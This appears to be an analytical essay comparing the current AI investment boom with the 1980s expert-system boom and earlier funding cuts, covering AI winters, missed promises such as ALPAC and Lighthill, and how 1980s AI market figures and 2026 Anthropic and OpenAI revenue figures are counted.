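# How the Current AI Boom Differs from Past AI Markets, and Which Lessons Carry Over

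## What an AI winter is and how to test a lesson from one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as following a conversation, diagnosing an illness or planning a delivery route. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and its funding has risen and fallen repeatedly since. The biggest boom before the current one came in the 1980s, when companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. That boom ended so badly that researchers began leaving the words "artificial intelligence" out of their funding proposals.

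The current boom is based on language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text and used in today's AI assistants and agents. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. People who expect this boom to end like the last one are usually drawing on a particular lesson from the 1980s. Whether that lesson holds in 2026 depends on what failed then, and understanding that failure requires knowing what buyers in the 1980s were buying.

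### Rules, shells and Lisp machines

An expert system has two parts. The rules hold what a specialist knows. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies any rule whose conditions hold, adds that rule's conclusion to the facts, and goes round again until no further rule applies. Suppose a computer maker wants to check orders before they reach the factory, and writes three rules:

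1. If an order has more than four disk drives, it needs a second disk controller.
2. If an order needs a second disk controller and the main cabinet has no free slot, it needs an extension cabinet.
3. If an order needs an extension cabinet, it needs a second power supply.

A customer orders six drives and fills the cabinet. Rule 1 applies. Its conclusion and the full cabinet together trigger rule 2, whose conclusion triggers rule 3. The engine then lists three parts that the customer forgot. Programmers call this forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward, starting with a question ("does this order need a second power supply?"), finding the rule that would settle it, and then looking up the facts that rule needs. Either way, the system has only what the rules contain. If the company releases an extension cabinet with its own power supply, rule 3 will keep adding a useless part until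 somebody rewrites the rule.

The example is a toy version of XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of minicomputers. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that XCON's first release had 480 rules, and he repeats DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Getting the rules was the slow part, because a "knowledge engineer" had to interview the specialists, draft rules, run them on test cases, trace each wrong answer back along the chain of rules, and return to the specialist to find out what to change.

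The engine contains nothing specific to disk drives, so a seller can market it by itself. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces this idea to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, whose designers kept the medical rules separate from the engine that applied them. Without those rules, it became EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN", and a model for commercial products. These products, called expert-system shells, were rule-processing software sold without rules, for buyers to fill with their own knowledge. Shells proved a poor business. Ted Senator explains in *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a paper for AAAI-26, a major AI conference, that most of the cost of an expert system lay in gathering the knowledge, and that customers wanted systems with the knowledge already inside. None of the four best-known shell vendors he follows (Teknowledge,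 Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp) exists today.

The boom also extended to hardware. Most AI researchers of the time programmed in Lisp. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations built to run the language well.

### Two winters, one of them doubtful

The phrase "AI winter" dates from the height of the expert-system boom. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott of XCON) asked a panel to imagine a worst case in which the Pentagon's big AI programme collapses within five years, the Japanese government drops its own, every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, but he thought the scenario unlikely. *The Dark Ages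 of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion.

Historians and journalists have since applied the phrase to two periods. In the usual telling, which Senator broadly follows, the chronology runs like this:

- 1956: a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches the field.
- Mid-1970s to 1980: the first winter, after a hostile British report and new limits on American defence research.
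- About 1980 to 1987: the expert-system boom. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, starts its Strategic Computing programme in 1983.
- About 1987 to the mid-1990s: the second winter. DARPA gives up its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987.
- 2012: neural networks make a breakthrough in computer vision, and investors begin to return.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and the present boom begins.

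Haigh thinks the first of these winters never happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the field grew during the 1970s. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the ACM, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. It had 3,500 by the middle of 1978, although the standard story treats those five years as the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also growing faster than the rest of computing. Haigh also finds that the term "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

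Haigh argues that nearly everyone remembers a winter because the people affected by tighter funding terms later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. They worked at a handful of elite laboratories, above all at MIT and Stanford, which had relied on large defence contracts with few conditions attached. Online summaries then attached specific dates to their memories, such as Wikipedia's 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

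Membership figures, though, measure interest rather than the funding that defines a winter, and Haigh presents his two series only as a first step. The National Research Council helps fill this gap with evidence that supports him. It reports that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" around 1970, while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. Some groups did suffer. DARPA later moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, and Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh was the intended target of the British report. But these were problems at particular laboratories, and AI in the 1970s had almost no commercial investment to lose.

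Sources agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s but disagree about when it ended. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that investors stopped funding start-ups, research grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak. Attendance reached its lowest point only around 1999. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in the same magazine, dates the winter through the 1990s and into the early 2000s, about a decade longer than Wikipedia does. The winter was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

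### What "bust" runs together

McDermott's nightmare scenario combined several disasters, and people who talk about an AI bust still tend to treat them as one. Three of these disasters need separate names.

A market bust is a sharp fall in AI share prices and new investment. A vendor shakeout is the failure or takeover of many AI sellers while use of the technology continues. An AI winter is a period of years in which research funding and commercial investment in AI both fall sharply. By that definition, there was a winter in the late 1980s but, on the evidence above, probably not in the mid-1970s.

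At least one member of the 1984 panel distinguished between these. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and the expert-system companies, but he expected the government to sustain its funding. He was right about the companies, and for a few years he was right about the funding. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which the US Department of Commerce based on a survey it did for Congress in the early 1990s, puts federal support at a lower level, about $150 million a year between 1989 and 1994. The two counts may not cover the same projects, so the implied drop of nearly half is a rough figure. Total research spending held level at just above $200 million a year from 1990.

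According to the same survey, the revenues of American AI vendors more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. But vendors "came and went by the dozens", and those in the survey made a profit as a group in only one of the four years from 1989 to 1992. So there was an almost pure vendor shakeout in the middle of the winter, in which customers bought more AI each year while vendors kept losing money and leaving the industry.

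The revenue growth reported by the Commerce Department also seems to conflict with *Between the Booms*, where Haigh writes that start-ups lost their funding as sales of their products and services slumped. Both claims could be true. The department's comparison starts in 1988, so it would miss a fall in 1987, and it covers all vendors, including newcomers selling neural networks and other techniques that had little to do with the expert-system firms of 1984. Total revenue could therefore have grown while sales at the famous companies slumped. However, Haigh gives no sales figures in that column, and the department had survey returns, so revenue growth is the better-supported claim for the years after 1988.

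Markets can also crash without a winter following. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but people kept building and using the internet, and firms that arrived later bought fibre-optic cable at bargain prices. Research funding can also fall without a market crash. In the United States, this happened to machine translation after a highly critical official report in 1966, when there was hardly any AI industry.

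The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, published in December 2025, calls the earlier busts "AI winters" but describes the effects of a market bust: households losing money on their shares, data centres standing underused, and electricity customers paying for power lines that nobody needs. These effects could be severe, and research laboratories may or may not lose their funding as a result. Evidence that AI shares are overpriced is therefore evidence for a market bust, but predicting a winter requires a further argument.

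### Three ways for a boom to end

The end of a boom involves what happens to the technology as well as to share prices and research budgets. Senator offers three possibilities for the technology.

Senator calls the worst outcome disillusionment. Expectations rise too high, the technology fails to meet them, and people become more pessimistic than the facts justify. Companies shut down their pilot projects, research funding dries up, and scientists describe the same work as "decision support" or "optimization" to get it past reviewers. Senator puts expert systems in this category. Under realism, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world. His example is the internet, and he thinks it "not inconceivable" that language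 models will be another.

Senator judged the slow deflation far more likely than the extremes, and hoped for it. He made this judgment in 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, and so before anything AI systems have done since.

His own examples fit the scheme less neatly than he suggests. Expert systems went through disillusionment and then, more quietly, something very like realism. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, and programmers in the 1990s used the same basic idea under the name "business logic". The internet boom was an explosion with a market bust in the middle. So the endings can follow one another, and a crash in share prices is not enough to tell which one is under way. An investor who sold internet shares in 1999 was right about the market, but would have been wrong to conclude that the internet was a fad.

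### Testing a lesson

Most lessons from the 1980s arrive as resemblances. There was special hardware then and there is special hardware now; there were grand promises then and there are grand promises now. But any two investment booms have a good deal in common, including booms that ended differently, so a resemblance by itself settles very little. A better test has three steps:

1. Name the mechanism by which the old thing collapsed, as a chain of causes and effects.
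2. Name the conditions which that mechanism needed.
3. Check whether those conditions hold now.

The lesson carries over if the conditions hold, however different the technology looks, and fails otherwise. Even if it fails, the boom may still end in some way that has no precedent in the 1980s. The second step is the most open to dispute, because nobody can rerun the expert-system boom without the defence budget or the Japanese competition to see which conditions were necessary.

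The failure of the Lisp machines might suggest that specialised AI hardware is a bad business, because cheaper general-purpose machines catch up with it. If that lesson carries over, the makers of today's AI chips should expect to fail as Symbolics did.

Lisp machines fairly clearly lost their market to cheaper general-purpose computers. Their makers built small numbers of costly machines and sold them mainly to research laboratories. Sun and Apollo sold workstations to far more customers, and the specialised machines could not keep up. Shells appeared that ran on the cheaper computers, and programmers began writing rule-based software in C and other common languages, so customers had little reason to pay extra for a Lisp machine. The National Research Council also cites the ties between this part of the market and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which was running into trouble.

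That could happen only if the specialist makers sold in small volumes, a cheaper general-purpose machine could do the same work, and demand depended heavily on one sponsor.

AI hardware no longer sells in small volumes. Chip makers shipped 3.85 million AI chips to data centres in 2023, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Senator points out that the sellers now include some of the best-capitalised corporations in existence, with Nvidia the most valuable of them. There is also no obvious counterpart to the Sun workstation. This time AI moved onto an existing general product first, and the specialised versions came later. AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough, ran on graphics processors because they were a cheap source of parallel computing. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years as newer ones come out, but customers who replace them are still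 buying AI chips.

Hardware makers still depend on a few buyers, though a small group of companies, rather than a single government programme, now does much of the buying. By June 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were putting a record 60 percent of their operating cash flow into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. If several of them cut their budgets at once, chip sales would fall steeply even if no cheaper machine had appeared. The Lisp machine is therefore a bad guide to whether ordinary computers will undercut Nvidia, but a better guide to what happens to a hardware maker when its largest customers stop ordering.

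## How missed promises ended earlier funding

People who expect the current AI boom to end badly usually argue that AI companies have promised too much, and that whoever is paying will lose patience when the promises fall due. This argument rests on a sequence that seems to recur in the history of the field. A researcher promises a result by a certain date and misses it, the funder asks for a review, the review is bad, and the funder stops paying. If the field has only one large funder, it then runs out of money.

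Most of the evidence comes from machine translation in the United States, AI research in Britain, and two DARPA programmes. None of these cases follows the full sequence.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 a computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists and government officials. IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), reports that the machine held 250 Russian words, some with numbered tags, and six rules for acting on the tags. For example, "gyeneral mayor" must become "major general" in English, so the linguists tagged the first Russian word 21 and the second 110. When the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, thought scientific writing in general might need as many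 as a hundred rules. He predicted that machine translation in important fields might well be a fact in "five, perhaps three years".

The promised five years ended in January 1959. Nobody had kept the promise, but the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA continued their funding. A review did not begin until 1964, when the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the agencies' request. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, and two of its members had once worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

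ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had yet translated general scientific text without human help and that none would soon. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics documents were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Corrected machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human contractors charged $33.

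There was also no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. The committee admitted that it might have taken a different attitude if the machines had been urgently needed.

ALPAC put spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) found from the committee's own appendix that this total also covered conferences, research abroad and ALPAC's expenses, and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million.

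Hutchins credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, but funders seem to have been leaving before it appeared. He lists projects that had already stopped, at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting in Science, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation.

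The committee had not recommended cuts quite this deep. It wanted the government to support the study of language by computer as a science. Pierce later suggested in writing that this research get $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres, after colleagues began to fear that readers of the report would cut it too.

Hutchins also objects to one of ALPAC's comparisons. ALPAC printed translations from the 1954 demonstration beside output from 1964 and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. They were, but IBM and Georgetown had built the demonstration to handle exactly those sentences, whereas the later systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. The demonstration had encouraged Dostert to expect too much, and the comparison with it made machine translation seem to have got worse when the later systems were doing a harder task.

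### The Lighthill report

In 1971, Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked Sir James Lighthill to survey AI. Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found Lighthill's expenses among his papers, covering thirty-nine days at £12.60 a day.

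Lighthill's survey appeared with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, by which he mainly meant building robots. He found some respectable results in automation and brain modelling, though fewer than people had hoped. Progress on the bridge was so poor that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

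Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trying combinations soon has too many to try. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten. The programs that worked avoided the problem by using a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His example was DENDRAL, which inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements.

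The promises Lighthill considered were mostly vaguer than Dostert's. He compared the state of the field with the "high hopes" of people who had entered it around 1950 and 1960. He also quoted some predictions with specific dates from letters scientists had sent him, including one that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. It was too early in 1972 to say that this prediction had failed, but he mentioned it because he thought the field's past record gave readers a reason to discount it.

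The council had its own reasons to want a sceptical answer. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were both asking for expensive American computers and that the council appears to have worried about the cost. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, but Lighthill may have needed little guidance, since Agar also argues that he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Edinburgh was poorly placed to defend AI research because its AI researchers had been quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and one of the most eminent, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, publicly took Lighthill's side.

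According to Bushell, money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Bushell describes the grant that had helped found the Edinburgh department only as "sizable". The next attempt at a major programme followed a review meeting in September 1982.

### A speech programme that met its targets

In July 1972, Lighthill wrote that large sums spent on getting machines to recognise ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". DARPA was then a year into a five-year speech recognition programme.

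The targets for that programme were unusually exact. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could understand anyone using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject. The system was supposed to understand connected speech from many speakers, get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and stay within a limit on computing time. Roberts committed $15 million, at $3 million a year, and planned to fund another five years afterwards.

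In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, which represented every sentence it could accept as a path through one large network of sounds and words. As it listened, it kept only the best path so far and a few close alternatives, which is one way to limit the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports a vocabulary of 1,011 words, an error rate of 5 percent and a response about ten times as fast as the target required. He calls it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to be "realized on time and within budget". Reddy helped to build Harpy, so he was not a neutral judge, but the numbers support him on most points. His claim is weakest on the target of "many speakers", because *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary by the programme's steering committee, counts five.

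DARPA ended the programme anyway and never funded the second five years. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the National Research Council's history, tentatively attributes this to a dispute about the tests. Nobody had settled in 1971 exactly how to measure success, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. One of the competing systems never went through the tests.

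The dispute came after Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Roberts and his successors had to defend AI on those terms, which may have been hard to do for a system that answered questions, phrased in a fixed grammar, about a collection of documents. The National Research Council does not tie the amendment to the end of the speech programme, so a link between them is only a plausible reading.

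Speech research survived because DARPA was not its only funder. IBM kept working on it and in 1975 hired James and Janet Baker, who had built another of the Carnegie Mellon systems. They later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a general-purpose dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA returned to speech in 1984. That time, its managers agreed on the tests with the researchers in advance and repeated them every year.

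### Strategic Computing

By 1984 DARPA was putting much larger sums into AI. It planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on the Strategic Computing programme, and it promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle, and the Navy a battle-management system. Contractors had trouble reaching the programme's milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems.

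In 1988, just after giving up the self-driving vehicle, DARPA spent $187 million on AI research, more than in any of the previous four years. But it cut basic AI research that year from $44 million to $36 million, while raising applied research from about $136 million to $151 million. The National Research Council describes a later shift in advanced computing away from AI and towards problems such as weather modelling. The Commerce Department's lower totals from 1989 suggest a real cut, but they are only roughly comparable and do not separate out Strategic Computing.

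### Cause or excuse

The record gives little support to the idea that missed promises caused these cuts. If they had, the money should have stopped fairly soon after a deadline passed, and keeping a promise should have protected it. Georgetown kept its funding for about four years after Dostert's deadline. Harpy met nearly all of its targets, yet DARPA still dropped the programme. The self-driving vehicle failed just before a record year for funding.

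Funders also had other reasons to stop. Human translators were cheap and plentiful, the computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted were expensive, and Congress wanted military research to have a military use. Missed promises were therefore closer to an excuse than a cause for cuts that already looked sensible, although officials without a good excuse may well have kept paying.

Promises did set the standard by which people judged the work. ALPAC began by naming two grounds for supporting research on language. The research could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it could clearly promise to save money or meet a practical need soon. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so it asked about cost, speed and demand. Machine translation did terribly on those questions, although ALPAC believed the same work had helped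 to start a revolution in linguistics. Researchers who had promoted their work as a way to translate Russian could not easily ask the government to value it for its insights into syntax.

Missed promises therefore seem to have ended funding only when the funder had its own reason to stop, the work relied on grants because it did not yet pay for itself, and there were few other sources of money.

### How often people keep dated promises

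Promised AI advances still tend to arrive late. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew") reports that only about 10 percent of dated AI promises were kept on time. The article is a repost of a study by the Chinese publication Dongcha Beating, which collected 239 public promises and predictions with a target year, going back to 1958. The 10 percent figure calls for some caution because the outcomes listed do not add up to 239.

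| Outcome | Promises | Share of those with an outcome | Share of all 239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% | 5% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% | 2% |
| Partly kept | 17 | 14% | 7% |
| Not kept so far | 89 | 72% | 37% |
| No outcome given | 115 | – | 48% |

The 10 percent refers to the 124 promises with an outcome. Most of the other 115 are presumably not due yet.

The sample is also lopsided. Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, mostly about self-driving cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots, and kept five of them on time. Self-driving accounts for 95 promises from all sources, of which six were kept. An average weighted so heavily toward one man and one technology is a weak guide to what the developers of language models will deliver. It also depends on which promises people remember well enough to collect, and spectacular failures are easier to remember than quiet successes such as Harpy,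 which met its target.

Huxiu draws a rule of thumb from the data that anything promised in AI within three years should be expected to take ten or more. The five promises that were kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised. Five is a small sample, but the unkept promises also support the rule, since half of them have already run for at least 3.7 times the promised period. The rule is reasonable for robotaxis, but it would be rash to apply it to a language-model company's forecast for next year without looking at that company's own record.

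Self-driving is a useful recent test of how missed promises affect funding. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their self-driving company. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxi fleets in several cities by 2019, but it only began charging passengers in San Francisco in June 2022. In 2025 dollars, investment in the self-driving companies that Huxiu tracks fell 85 percent, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023. It then recovered to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

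Private investment in AI as a whole fell by only 28 percent between 2021 and 2023. Investors lost patience with self-driving but put money into other kinds of AI, which limited the overall decline, roughly as IBM's support did for speech research on a smaller scale. As with the funding cuts after ALPAC, missed promises may not fully explain the drop, because interest rates rose and technology shares fell in the same years.

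### Who judges now

DARPA supplied most of the money for American AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, so a change of mind in one office could stop a whole line of work. To stop the current boom, cloud companies, venture investors, lenders, governments and paying customers would have to lose confidence at about the same time, or a few of the largest would have to do so together.

Those who pay for AI today also learn about failure sooner. The agencies that funded machine translation had no broad comparison with human translators until ALPAC made one, about ten years after the funding began. Today outsiders run public tests on a new language model within days of its release, a faster and more open version of the yearly speech evaluations DARPA ran from the 1980s. This makes it harder for a large gap between promise and performance to go unnoticed. But the tests don't show whether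 anybody needs the product at its price, which ALPAC also asked, because a model can score well on all of them and still cost more than the work is worth to the buyer.

Investors now do part of the review panel's job by buying and selling shares, and their judgments are quick and easy to reverse. Huxiu reports that Nvidia lost 46 percent of its market value within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. In 1973, a review panel's judgment that harsh might have closed a laboratory. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering. But because every investor sees the same prices, a long fall could lead many separate funders to stop paying at once.

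Public warnings are an unreliable sign that missed promises are ending AI funding. Huxiu counts 58 warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. Investment rose to a record over the same period.

The older cases suggest watching the terms of funding, because these can change before the amount does. DARPA became more demanding around 1970 while funding for its laboratories was holding up, and it cut basic research in 1988 while its AI budget was still growing. The modern equivalents would be customers signing shorter contracts, or boards approving a data centre only once a tenant has agreed to rent it.

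Follow-on funding is the other indicator to watch, because the speech programme ended when DARPA declined to fund a second five years. For start-ups, the equivalent decision comes at the next funding round. The typical AI company in Huxiu's data waited 15 months between rounds in 2021 and seven in 2026. If that wait lengthens again and more companies have to accept lower valuations than in their previous round, investors will have become disappointed, however well the latest models score on public tests.

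## Measuring the two markets on the same basis

Government agencies could stop funding machine translation partly because it earned almost nothing of its own. People who think the current boom is safer than earlier ones often point to AI companies' large sales. Expert systems had paying customers too, so the argument depends on how much sellers took in then and now. Published figures vary widely. Two figures for the 1985 AI market differ almost ninefold, and two for Anthropic's 2025 revenue differ twofold, mostly because they count different things.

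### What the 1980s figures count

In *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a report for software executives, the market-research firm INPUT estimated the AI market at $65 million in 1984 and forecast $115 million for 1985 and $885 million for 1990. Histories of AI often repeat a much higher figure of $1 billion for 1985.

INPUT counted what users spent on AI software and services. About $68 million of the 1985 total was for professional services, in which consultants and programmers built a system for one customer. Software products accounted for only $20 million. The rest went on other services and on turnkey systems, which usually combine the software with a computer. INPUT left out Lisp machines sold separately and the salaries of employees who built AI systems for their own company. It also left out robots and machine vision because it thought most of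 them used pattern matching rather than AI.

The billion-dollar figure is rarely defined, and it is plausible only if it includes most of those omissions. Hardware alone probably can't explain the difference. INPUT priced the most expensive packages at about $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation to run them. At those prices, equipment would add little more than a third to the cost of the software, which would leave most of the nearly $900 million gap unexplained. If the billion was spent at all, most of it probably went to in-house work, and some to robots and vision systems.

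The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* has better figures for 1993. The department estimated the world market at about $900 million and the North American part at about $600 million. AI vendors collected just over $200 million of the North American total. The Pentagon and a handful of large corporations, such as AT&T and IBM, accounted for most of the rest by building systems for themselves. In-house work on expert systems, at $171 million, was nearly equal to vendor sales of $150 million. Vendors sold only about $32 million of the $150 million total for neural networks and fuzzy logic (a way of controlling machines with degrees of truth instead of yes or no).

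| Figure | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "A billion dollars" | 1985 | Rarely defined |
| $115 million | 1985 | Spending on AI software and services, without in-house work or separate hardware |
| $900 million | 1993 | Vendor sales and in-house systems, worldwide |
| $600 million | 1993 | Vendor sales and in-house systems, North America |
| Just over $200 million | 1993 | Sales and licence fees of North American vendors, including exports |

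An in-house system has no selling price, so a figure for it is an estimate of what somebody spent. That spending is good evidence that large organisations found AI useful, but little evidence about whether a company could survive by selling it. A vendor shakeout depends on the latter, so the relevant figure for the 1993 market is the $200 million.

### INPUT's forecast and its outcome

INPUT expected the market to reach $200 million in 1986, and its forecast for 1990 assumed growth of 50 percent a year for five years. That forecast appears to have been far too high. According to the Commerce Department, vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, when it was $200 million. It must therefore have been below about $100 million in 1988, and in 1990 it was probably between that level and the 1993 figure.

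The two counts don't match exactly. INPUT may have included consulting by firms that the department did not treat as AI vendors, and adding foreign vendors might raise the 1993 figure to $300 million. Even so, differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 1988 figure is also lower than INPUT's figure for 1985. If the counts are close enough to compare, this would fit Haigh's account of slumping sales in the late 1980s.

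INPUT gave four reasons to expect growth: fear of Japan's government AI project, cheaper computers, the Pentagon's interest, and companies' hopes of beating their competitors with AI. Two of the four depended on governments. INPUT also warned that customers were confused about what AI was, that systems cost too much, and that there were too few knowledge engineers, without whom expert systems "may come to a grinding halt". Its analysts still forecast growth of 50 percent a year, even though they had seen several of the real obstacles.

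### Sales without profits

The vendors mostly lost money. The Commerce Department examined the accounts of four large, publicly traded AI vendors and found that from 1988 to 1993 they lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million, or 22 cents per dollar of revenue. The companies in its survey did better, losing about $11 million on revenue of $224 million from 1989 to 1992. The department blamed much of that loss on the collapse of the mainframe business.

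*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI start-ups of the 1980s, lists confusion between products and consulting among the main reasons they stumbled. Professional services made up almost 60 percent of the market in 1985, according to INPUT. A software company can produce another copy of a finished program for almost nothing, but a company that builds a new expert system for each customer has to pay knowledge engineers every time, so doubling its sales means nearly doubling its staff. Phillips also blames inexperienced managers, tools that customers didn't know how to use, and a failure to notice that offices were moving to personal computers.

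### Booked revenue and run rate

Anthropic's sales figures come in two forms. Booked revenue is what a company has earned over a period under accounting rules. Run rate is revenue from a short recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, the company booked $4.585 billion in 2025 but ended the year with a run rate of $9 billion.

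Both numbers can be right because sales were so much higher in December than in January. If monthly sales grow tenfold over a year at a steady pace, the year's booked revenue is only about 43 percent of the year-end run rate. If sales double, it is about 74 percent, and if they don't grow at all, the two are equal. The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its booked revenue.

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, according to prospectus figures reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion for the third quarter alone. Over the twelve months to September, Anthropic booked about $35 billion. Its run rate at the end of October was about $81 billion,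 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). An investor's choice between these two figures matters because, at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Sacra lists for 2026, the company is worth about 19 times its run rate but 42 times its booked revenue for the twelve months.

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so its figures come from company statements and leaks. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is $40 billion a year, but annualised revenue at the end of September was about $50 billion, presumably because September was better than July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was unchanged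 two months later, and that OpenAI was running nearly 20 percent below its own projections for the quarter. September's run rate was therefore a roughly accurate guide to the next two months, while extending the summer's growth would have overestimated revenue.

Companies can also differ in how they count sales through a middleman. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, which keeps $25. The AI developer can book revenue of $100 and a cost of $25, or it can book revenue of $75. Its profit is the same, but its revenue is a third higher under the first method (gross) than under the second (net). The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* describes Anthropic as counting such sales gross. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) describes a revision of OpenAI's annualised figure from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different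 accounting. Both sources are weak, but they are a reason not to make too much of which company is ahead.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Cloud companies are another layer of the AI market. They rent out AI chips and sell access to models, but they also sell ordinary storage and hosting, so their total revenue is a poor measure of AI sales. Part of their AI revenue can be estimated from what their customers spend. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, most of which presumably went to the cloud companies and others that rent it computers.

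Adding Anthropic's sales to what its computing suppliers earn from it overstates the market by counting the same money twice. Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2 billion over those nine months, and it spent 57 cents of each dollar on computing, so the combined total would be $52 billion. One of those suppliers is SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month at the full rate, according to Analytics Drift, which cites SpaceX's share-sale filing, so about $15 billion a year can appear in the sales of two AI developers.

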